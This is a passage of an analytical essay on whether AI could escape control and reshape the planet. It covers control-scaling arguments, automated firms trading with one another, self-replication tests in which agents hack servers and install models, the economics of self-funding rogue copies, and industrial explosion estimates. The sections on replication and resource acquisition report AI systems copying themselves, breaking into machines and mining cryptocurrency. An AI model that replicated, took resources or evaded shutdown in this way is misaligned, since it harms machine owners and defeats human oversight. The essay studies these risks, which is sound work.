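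A comment under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* condenses the dispute about control into a formula:

y = x^a − x^b.

Here x is the AI's capability, x^a is the power of its control system, x^b is the amount that needs controlling, and y is the AI's net effect on the world. If b is larger than a, the effect turns negative as soon as x passes 1, and it gets worse from there. Nobody in the thread has measured a or b. The crossing point at 1 also comes from an unstated assumption that control and the need for it start out equal. Suppose instead that control starts out ten times stronger than necessary. It then fails when capability has grown by a factor of

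10^(1/(b − a)).

The factor is ten if b exceeds a by 1, but ten billion if b exceeds a by only 0.1, and the AI might never reach that. Even a proof that b is larger than a would leave open whether the failure comes soon enough to matter.

Petillo compares runaway parts of an AI to cancer, because the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells but a few resist it and kill the host. A whale has vastly more cells than a mouse and lives much longer, yet whales don't seem to get correspondingly more cancer. Elephants carry extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. In this case, at least, control has kept up with size. But large animals evolved these defences because those without them died young and left fewer offspring. A planet-wide AI would have no such history of failed predecessors, so it would have to design its defences in advance.

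Several commenters think an AI that was smart enough to run the planet and cared about people would work out Landry's argument for itself. They say it could then stop modifying itself, keep some tasks in human hands so that it still depended on people, or help humanity for twenty years and then shut itself down. One commenter suggests building in a device that switches the AI off whenever people come to harm, which would make it depend on human survival, as it does not by nature.

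Petillo replies that somebody else would then build an AI without such restrictions, which would make the safe one irrelevant. A shutdown that came too late might even make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would remain. The commenters answer that the first such AI could prevent anyone from building a second. If it could, competition between AIs would end, and Landry would have to rely entirely on competition between the parts of a single AI.

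The critic under *The Control Problem* also asks why there are still cows in India. Most Hindus have refused to eat them for many generations, which suggests that a more intelligent species can restrain itself even to its own disadvantage. Another commenter offers an economic explanation, that a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one because it wanders and feeds on other people's land. If that is why the custom lasted, people spared cows because they benefited from it, and Landry's defenders deny that machines would benefit from sparing people.

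The critic concludes that these arguments support practical unsolvability, not logical unsolvability. Ellen answers that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right, but practical unsolvability is a much weaker claim than logical impossibility, and it leaves room for control to improve.

### Automated companies that trade with each other

Companies already compete and copy each other's methods, so an economic version of the argument doesn't need machines that reproduce. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells it as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Software firms sell a tool that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that automate more can make deals faster, so the others follow. Soon, automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade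 mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this a production web, and it can keep running without outside input.

At first people get plenty of cheap goods. Then the firms switch from banks to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms are too well defended. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out. No single company causes this, and if one held back, the others would take its place.

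Automated companies could keep growing without selling more to people, because they can be each other's customers, as when a mine buys robots from a factory that buys the mine's metal. Suppose people spend 100 units a year, and the companies' spending on each other also starts at 100 but doubles every five years. After twenty years the companies spend 1,600, and people account for about 6% of demand. People are no poorer than before, but they have to bid for land against much richer buyers.

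But a farmer who sells that field for ten times what it could earn from wheat can buy food from elsewhere for as long as others still grow it, and the profits of the automated firms belong to their shareholders. Competition alone would make these owners rich. People would starve only if they lost their property, if most of them owned none to begin with, or if the owners lost control of what they own. Critch's story relies on this loss of control, since the board members don't understand their own companies. AI systems that reliably told their owners the truth would remove much of the problem, so the production web is partly a story about AI systems that don't do what their owners want.

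Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), give a reason why ownership might not protect people for long. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, a government could fund itself by taxing automated firms, much as some oil states rely on oil, and it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People's losses of economic and political influence reinforce each other, because wealthy firms can influence the laws that determine who stays wealthy. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the loss of human influence, and an uninhabitable planet is only one possible result. But if voters could no longer change planning laws, they couldn't use them to protect farmland, even if they all saw what was happening.

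These economic versions depend much more on society than Landry's theory does, since his could apply on a planet with no money or governments. They require markets in which expansion stays profitable, rules that let automated firms buy up land and energy, and governments that fail to change those rules in time. But they don't require an impossibility proof, and they could play out in decades because managers deliberately copy profitable methods. They are also easier to interrupt. A monopoly or a strict regulator might end the race between companies, whereas Landry thinks selection would continue among the parts of whatever remained.

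### What evidence could tell these versions apart

Researchers could run the same AI agents in a simulated economy with and without rivals. If the agents piled up resources even without rivals, that would suggest a goal or a habit from training, whereas if they did so only when rivals threatened to displace them, that would support Critch's view. Testing Landry's theory would require a longer experiment, in which a group of agents updates its own code over thousands of rounds while inspectors try to keep the group at a fixed size. If expansionist variants kept spreading despite good inspectors, that would support his theory.

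A single incident will rarely show whether an AI sought growth or selection produced it. The coding agent ROME mined cryptocurrency during training. It had no obvious competitor, but reinforcement learning is itself a kind of selection, since it keeps whatever behaviour earned reward. The mining could have come from something like a goal or been a by-product that training happened not to remove.

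Ordinary business data would be more informative about the economic versions. Useful measures would include how much automated firms sell to each other, whether their owners can still order them to pass up a profitable expansion, and how long a firm that does so keeps its customers. For Landry's theory, the most useful measure is the cost of inspecting each unit of machinery as a system grows. If that cost kept rising, it would suggest that b is larger than a, while a flat or falling cost would count against the theory. But Landry hasn't said how quickly the drift should appear, so the theory's defenders could explain away even a century without drift.

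## Can AI systems copy themselves, and can they build what they run on?

In tests, AI systems can copy themselves onto other computers that researchers have prepared, and they have become much better at it since 2024. No AI system can build the computers it runs on, and without new hardware, copying can't lead to planet-scale growth.

### Copying under test

A language model needs less skill to copy itself than the word "self-replication" suggests. It can't normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that can type commands into a computer could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. The new instance needs enough memory, the software that runs the model, and a harness, which is an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

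In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. Alibaba's model produced a separate, working copy in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's in 5 of 10. A successful run could take more than 30 steps. In some failed runs, Meta's model didn't account for the copy needing its own running language model, and started a dummy server instead. In another, the system responded to a possible conflict between two programs by shutting down the server that was running its own model.

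The "red line" in the title is a strong description of this result, because the researchers had asked for the copy, the files were in the system's own working folder, and the machine had eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), enough to run two copies at once. The trials tested installing a copy but not obtaining a computer to run it on. The Fudan University team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), contrasts its test of the whole task with earlier evaluations that covered only subtasks, but a test of the whole task can be easier than a test of one part if someone has already done the hardest parts.

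The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these parts separately with RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 tasks such as passing a financial service's identity check or buying computing time from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computers, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged that they were still unlikely to succeed in the real world, where a system would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

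If there were four stages and a system had a 60% chance of completing each one, independently of the others, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. Over ten attempts, however, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. High scores on separate tasks therefore overstate what a system can do in one attempt. A low score for the whole sequence is reassuring only if somebody notices the failures and stops the system from trying again.

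In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown experiments, tested a longer sequence that included breaking into another computer. They gave an agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable server and told it to break in and install a working model there. The table gives the results for three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT), excluding runs in which the model refused.

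| Model | Released | Working copies / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |

The agents installed a model from Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen family rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% measures skill at breaking in and installing software, and a Claude model trying to escape would also have to steal its own weights. Smaller Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them, which runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of its runs. Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about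 15%.

Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, because it usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. This fits AISI's finding that models were weaker at the later stages. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that weakness.

In another test, a Qwen model copied itself through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the chain there, with the last copy still working.

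Real targets would be harder, because each test server had a single simple weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. But the results probably understate what later models can do, because the newest Claude and GPT models in the test date from early 2026 and success rates had been rising quickly.

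### Would they copy themselves unasked?

In all these tests, someone asked the model to copy itself, so the results show ability but give little evidence of whether models would try without being asked. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down services to reclaim their resources.

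Such tests are difficult to interpret because engineers routinely start extra copies of a program to keep a service running, and a model that does the same may just be carrying out its task. It would be more worrying if the model kept making copies after the service no longer needed them, or exceeded an explicit limit on their number.

Companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

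### Why copies don't add hardware

Suppose each copy tries once an hour to install another and succeeds 19% of the time, the rate of the largest Qwen model in its first round of tests. The number of copies would double about every four hours. If there were 10,000 suitable, vulnerable machines, the copies would fill them in a little over two days without adding to the number of chips in the world. Some of the machines might run at a higher load, but most of the damage would be to their owners, who would lose the use of them.

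AI copies that earn enough to cover their own costs could last longer than copies that steal. According to Air and colleagues, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent can fund itself when its expected income at least covers the cost of running its model, using other software, renting computers, making payments and retrying failed work.

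A small example uses the rental prices that Air and colleagues give. The smaller Qwen models need one GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy pays $36 a day. If it pays another $4 for everything else and earns $50, it has $10 left. Suppose that starting another copy costs $1,200 in deposits, failed attempts and set-up. The population then grows at a daily rate of

g = (R − C) / F − d,

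where R is a copy's daily income, C its daily cost, F the cost of starting another and d the fraction of copies that people shut down each day. With no shutdowns, g is 10/1,200, or 0.83% a day, and the population doubles in about 83 days. If people shut down more than 0.83% of the copies each day, the population shrinks. In other words, a copy has to survive for 120 days on average just to replace itself.

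The surplus is also fragile. If the rent rose from $1.50 to $2 an hour, still within the quoted range, the copy would cost $52 a day to run and would lose money. Copies competing for the same GPUs and customers would raise the rent and lower the price of their service. If customers would pay at most a million dollars a day in total for the service, the income could support about 25,000 copies. At half a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would use 12.5 megawatts, or about 0.02% of the average draw of the world's data centres in 2025.

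*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents designed to sell a service and use the bitcoin they earn to rent servers for more agents. A person starts the first agent. The tests ran the real code against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market. The agents rent servers that somebody else has built and can switch off, although the paper describes this as acquiring physical infrastructure.

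Renting can still lead to new hardware, because a company whose servers are all in use has a reason to buy more. But the copies would need a great deal of money for this to matter on a planetary scale. At $40 a day for each half kilowatt, renting enough new machines to double the 2025 power use of data centres would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. Until AI systems could do this work themselves, people would also have to approve the sites, make the chips and build the power plants, so rogue copies would be additional customers for the same industry.

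### Von Neumann's factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) describes his first model, a factory in a room full of parts. The factory contains a universal constructor, which can follow instructions to assemble any machine in the factory, including itself.

The new factory also needs a copy of the instructions, or it can't build a third factory. But if the instructions had to describe themselves, that description would need a description too, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions twice. The constructor follows them to build the machines, and then a copier duplicates them without interpreting them.

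*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* sets out the parts: a universal constructor A, a tape copier B and a controller C, which together make up the machine D, and a tape I(D) that describes D. One round of reproduction is then

D + I(D) → D + I(D) + D + I(D).

Living cells work similarly. They read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. *Self-Replicating Language Models* applies the scheme to language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Each model has to write out a "genome", a program that trains an offspring to write out the same program. Copying a file of weights, by contrast, produces an identical model, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

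Von Neumann's model shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but not that it is practical. The factory in the model starts with a supply of finished parts, and on a planet something has to make those parts.

### Closure and the last few per cent

In engineering, a replicating system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. Full closure is extremely demanding. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, points out that the factory must make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. The tools have components too, so the list of things to make keeps growing until everything on it can be made from other things on it. Ellery counts energy and information as well as matter, since a factory that can make all its own parts still fails if it can't power itself or lacks the instructions.

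When a factory is designed to make all its own parts, the last few per cent by mass are usually the hardest. If it can already make 96% of its mass, the missing 4% may require more kinds of machinery than all the rest. The 96% might be mostly steel frames, pipes and cables, which a few furnaces and machine tools can produce. The 4% would include bearings, sensors, lubricants and chips, each of which has its own industry. A factory that included those industries would be much larger and would need still more kinds of parts.

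Imports can fill the gap while the system is small. The table shows how much an imaginary 100-tonne factory and its descendants would have to import as their number doubled. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories and the twentieth adds about 524,000.

| Closure by mass | Imports per new factory | Imports in the tenth doubling | Imports in the twentieth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | about 5,100 tonnes | about 5.2 million tonnes |
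| 99% | 1 tonne | about 510 tonnes | about 520,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | about 51 tonnes | about 52,000 tonnes |

Cutting the imports to a tenth allows only 3.3 more doublings before the factories need the same tonnage again. If the outside supplier can't grow, the exponential growth ends and the number of new factories each year settles at the number the supplier can support. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) likewise argues that leaving closure incomplete for factories in space saves effort at first but requires very large launches from Earth later.

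NASA studied self-replicating factories for the Moon in the summer of 1980. A chapter of the proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), includes a design in which one part of the factory turns lunar soil into feedstock, another turns the feedstock into machine parts, and a universal constructor assembles the parts into a new factory. According to NASA's abstract of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the factory would be automated but remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so people on Earth could still supply some of the information.

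The study designed the factory only on paper, and it argued that closure was plausible without demonstrating it. A rigorous demonstration would have to list every distinct part in the factory, down to the washers and springs, and show how the factory could make each one. Freitas, who co-edited the proceedings, also wanted designs to meet practical tests, such as costing far less than the gross national product to develop and solving the problems of reliability and repair.

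In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt described a self-replicating system for use on Earth. Their minimal system, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), consists of a large field of solar cells and a colony of specialised machines called auxons, which use sunlight, dirt and air to expand the field and build more machines. Discover's *robot build thyself* describes a hypothetical version in the New Mexico desert, where suitcase-sized robots would run on ceramic tracks among the solar panels. Digger robots would scrape up an inch of soil, and transport robots would carry it to electric ovens that extract metals such as iron and aluminium.

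Such a colony is much closer to the habitability scenario than a factory on the Moon, because it makes more of itself and spreads over land. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives the general rule for lunar machines that closure favours common minerals and simple designs over sophisticated ones. The colony could also use common minerals, since ordinary soil contains iron, aluminium and silicon. But today's AI runs on chips, which are among the most sophisticated products people make, so a colony that could make its own tracks and ovens might still depend on imported chips.

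### What one chip would demand

An advanced AI chip begins as quartz. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to produce silicon that is about 99% pure, which is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips. A chemical plant turns the silicon into a gas, distils it and turns it back into a solid with less than about one impurity per billion atoms. Another factory melts the purified silicon in a crucible, grows a single large crystal from it and slices the crystal into wafers. The crucible must be made from unusually pure quartz, much of which comes from a few mines in North Carolina.

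The wafers then go to a chip factory, or fab, where making an advanced chip takes around three months and often more than a thousand steps. In lithography, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns. Each has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors smooth almost to the atom. It produces ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Other machines etch the pattern, deposit metals and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

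After that, another factory cuts up the wafer and joins the chips to memory chips, which come from separate fabs. A server also needs circuit boards, power supplies, cables and cooling equipment, and the building that houses it needs transformers and a power plant.

Each of these items has its own supply chain. The light-sensitive coating is a tiny part of the material that passes through a fab, but it comes from specialised chemical plants with their own valves, pumps and filters. The lithography machine contains chips, so chip production depends on earlier chips. The world economy already makes everything it uses, but it relies on human labour. For an AI to do without people, machines would have to do the work people do now at every stage, including repairs and tasks that nobody has written down.

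In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how hard it would be to replace that unwritten work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating the work would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

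Her first answer is more convincing for the fab than for the rest of the supply chain. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to automate production of the thousands of upstream components. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would do most of that work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from broad training. If that's right, valve factories won't each need a separate automation project. But robots learn from data on physical practice, which is slower and more expensive to collect than text.

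An AI could also avoid parts of the chain. It might stockpile chips, since they are light and easy to store. A thousand years' supply at the present rate of use would be ample for a system that stayed the same size, but if use doubled every year, the stock would run out in about ten years. It might also make simpler chips with older lithography. These would need more electricity for the same computation, so the system would gain closure but have a larger physical footprint. Cotra, in an essay from the start of 2026, suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. That would bypass the chip industry, but it would depend on technology that nobody has invented.

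### How soon could machines replace the people?

Cotra's plague test for self-sufficient AI depends on deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run power plants wouldn't pass if people still ran them. To keep growing, the system would have to find new sources of energy and materials and adapt to the heat and pollution of its own industry. In her essay, she says such a system might exist within five years. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

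Lee accepts that test for the debate but thinks meeting it would take a much larger workforce. Machines would need to replace people in mines, in forests, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces, which he thinks would take between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. He allows 10 to 20 years to reach that number from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities, and he thinks no such prototype exists yet.

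That estimate is closer to Cotra's than their forecasts suggest. If factories made 10,000 capable humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after about 17. Both would accept roughly this rate of growth once it had begun. Cotra thinks today's machines may already be at the start of it, whereas Lee thinks we haven't reached the starting point and nobody can say when we will.

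When the two spoke, companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which both agreed were not very useful. Robots can dance and walk, which Lee says is easier for them than it looks because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect the necessary training data. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and laser ranging to their cameras. Cotra points to progress in software, including a Google DeepMind system that let robots cope with small changes in their surroundings.

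How long robots last may matter as much as how dexterous they are. The number of robots at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. At 10,000 a year, robots that last five years give a workforce of 50,000, while robots that last a week and can't be repaired give a workforce of only about 190. Robots could repair one another, but that would take them away from other work and require spare parts.

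Lee's best evidence comes from simpler machines. Starship makes delivery robots that are little more than boxes on wheels, and they already seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus six years before the debate. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will still need years to deploy them widely. These cases show that a machine can spread slowly even after its basic technology works. They are weaker evidence about the future Cotra expects, in which AI systems design the factories and solve the maintenance problems.

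Lee also thinks companies will have little reason to automate the last part of most jobs. A robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if a person puts the box of parts beside it, and a humanoid that carries the box may cost more than the person. This is a strong argument against full self-sufficiency in a market where people are available, but it is weaker if labour becomes scarce or an AI has its own reasons to do without people.

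AI systems would need fewer people long before they needed none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. She can imagine this falling to thousands, who might wear cameras and earpieces and carry out an AI's instructions alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher because the last 1% of each job is spread across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. An AI industry may not need to be fully independent of people to harm the planet, since workers who depend on their wages could keep doing the remaining work.

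AI infrastructure might also become independent of people long before it grows rapidly. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three stages of automation in a sector. At adequacy, machines can produce at least a little without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Tractors add enormously to the harvest, but they would stand still without people. An AI industry that had just reached adequacy could outlive humanity and still double very slowly, if at all.

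Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots quickly became cheaper, more reliable and more numerous, even if their hands were still poor, because factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. She also wants somebody to map the whole production chain, count the people, machines and power plants that a population of millions of AI systems needs, and then track how many of those people could disappear without affecting the AI.

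## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

A fully automated industry could double about once a year with today's production methods, according to separate estimates by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. The first doubling from the present economy would probably take several years, and later ones might take only months. They call this an industrial explosion, in which physical production would grow faster and faster once machines could do all the work of making more machines. Both estimates assume that AI and robots can already replace every worker, so they are little help in predicting whether or when the explosion will happen.

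### Why labour sets the pace now

Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, *The Great Inflection?*, lists the usual three inputs to production: capital (machinery, tools and buildings), labour and ideas. Factories can make more capital, and any number of people can use the same idea at once, but factories can't make more workers. A bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers gains little from an eleventh oven, and a country with a fixed workforce likewise soon runs out of profitable places to put new machines. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

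Robots that could do any job would lift this cap because factories can make robots. Industry could then build the workforce for each new factory, so reinvesting far more of the output would make sense. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that growth sped up in the Industrial Revolution for a similar reason, when new technology freed production from its dependence on land. It also warns that little can be learned from current data about how close AI is to freeing production from its dependence on labour.

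### Capital that makes capital

Suppose $100 of automated capital makes $50 of new capital each year. If all of it goes back into production, there is $150 after one year and $225 after two, so the capital doubles in about 1.7 years. If people consume half of the output, growth falls to 25% a year and doubling takes about 3.1 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out every year, the two doubling times rise to about 2.1 and 5 years.

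A real economy has many industries that depend on each other. Steel mills need machines, machine makers need steel, and both need electricity. If machine production outgrew steel production, it would soon run short of steel. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying factory on paper, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can keep growing together. In matrix form, with all output reinvested,

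x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the goods they use up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, B the capital they need, and g is the growth rate. With only one industry, this reduces to

g = (1 − a − d) / b.

If each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of goods and 5 cents of replacements, and needs one dollar of capital, then the growth rate g is 0.5, or 50% a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years, compared with 1.7 years if growth compounds yearly. Running the same plant for twice as many hours halves b, the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, which roughly doubles the growth rate.

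### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. An entry might give the electricity and ore a smelter buys for each dollar of aluminium it sells. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method in detail and uses 398 of the industries.

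In the calculation, robots and data centres replace all human workers. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder uses an estimate that a quadrillion operations per second could match a human brain, although the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Apart from the automation, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and the economy doesn't trade with other countries.

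The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumption added | Present working hours | Round the clock, with realistic downtime | Every hour, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| They cost what Binder estimates | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 16 | 12 | 7 |
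| Buildings take 6 months, equipment 1 month | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two columns, since robots can work at night but furnaces and cutting tools still need maintenance. With delays included, such an economy would double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. His article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, between the 15 and 26 months in the bottom row. "About a year" is therefore a fair estimate of the doubling time at maximum growth, but an economy that kept today's working hours and also fed its people well would need about three years to double.

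Binder's claim in the article that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth seems too strong. In the series, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 under round-the-clock operation, before accounting for any delays. An 18-month doubling time is still extremely fast by historical standards, but the change is large and depends on costs that nobody can yet measure.

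In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Robot making would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. An industrial explosion would therefore consist mostly of ordinary heavy industry, so monitoring data centres alone would miss nearly all of the growth.

### The first doubling takes longest

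Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it couldn't start growing at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how quickly the mix of industries could change without cutting living standards. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest essential industries to double, since they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. With a half-year construction delay and half of output saved, utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would speed this up by a few months at most.

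Starting small would delay the growth of an automated industry surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP in it each year, about the share the US now invests in physical capital, the economy's total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve years, because the sector is 130 times smaller and needs about seven extra doublings, each taking about a year. An automated industry that looks negligible could therefore match the output of the whole economy in little more than a decade.

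A weakness of that result is that the simple model sets no minimum size for the automated sector. A small sector couldn't make all its own parts, so it could grow only as fast as its outside suppliers allowed.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar speed with much rougher arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect three stages. In the first, people would still do the physical work, directed by AI systems that watch them through cameras. This might bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers taking manual jobs. In the second stage, robots would replace the people and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines would build almost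 anything that physics allows.

For the second stage, they first ask how long factories take to produce their own value in new capital. They report that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion in value with $5.4 billion of capital in 2022. They evidently mean trillions, since US manufacturing produces about a thousand times more than the printed figure, but the error doesn't affect the ratio. They also print the formula upside down, as value divided by capital. Their worked example correctly divides capital by value, so a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion in value a year needs two years.

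Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less, mainly because AI management might speed up production two- to fourfold. Their 2.1-year starting figure is also a little too long, because it assumes new capital sits idle until the doubling is complete. If new capital were used immediately, the same ratio would give about 1.4 years.

Their second approach estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average worker, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot from a factory that already exists. Owners now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, and if the number of robots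 doubled every year, they would have to recover it in about one year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the design and planning cheaply. They put less weight on this method.

The factory correction also explains why Binder's economy takes around a year to double even though his robots can pay for themselves in six weeks. The mines, power plants and machine shops have to double as well, and they pay for themselves much more slowly.

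The main text of Forethought's note says the first doublings would take about a year, but the end of its appendix says "on the order of a few years". The difference hardly matters because the inputs are so rough.

### How the doublings could get shorter

In many industries, costs fall by a fairly regular percentage each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many doublings halve the cost, including two to ten for energy technologies and about three for the economy as a whole. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took a year.

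| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| The rate stays constant | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold increase. If the pattern never ended, each of the last three rows would reach an infinite number of robots within ten years, so the pattern must break down at some point. Some of the underlying figures measure units produced and others measure research spending, and engineers gathered all of them from industries run by people.

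In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder makes a more cautious estimate. He considers only methods that people use now or have used before, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Firms without human workers could eliminate offices and payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

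If robots make labour nearly free, some old production methods would allow faster growth than modern ones. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people per tonne of steel than a modern mill, but it used less machinery. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of the US economy, with labour treated as free, has more than halved over the past seventy years because firms kept replacing workers with equipment.

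Construction delays limit how much these improvements can achieve. If capital makes a times its own value each year, and new capital starts work after a delay of T years, the growth rate solves

g = a × e^(−gT).

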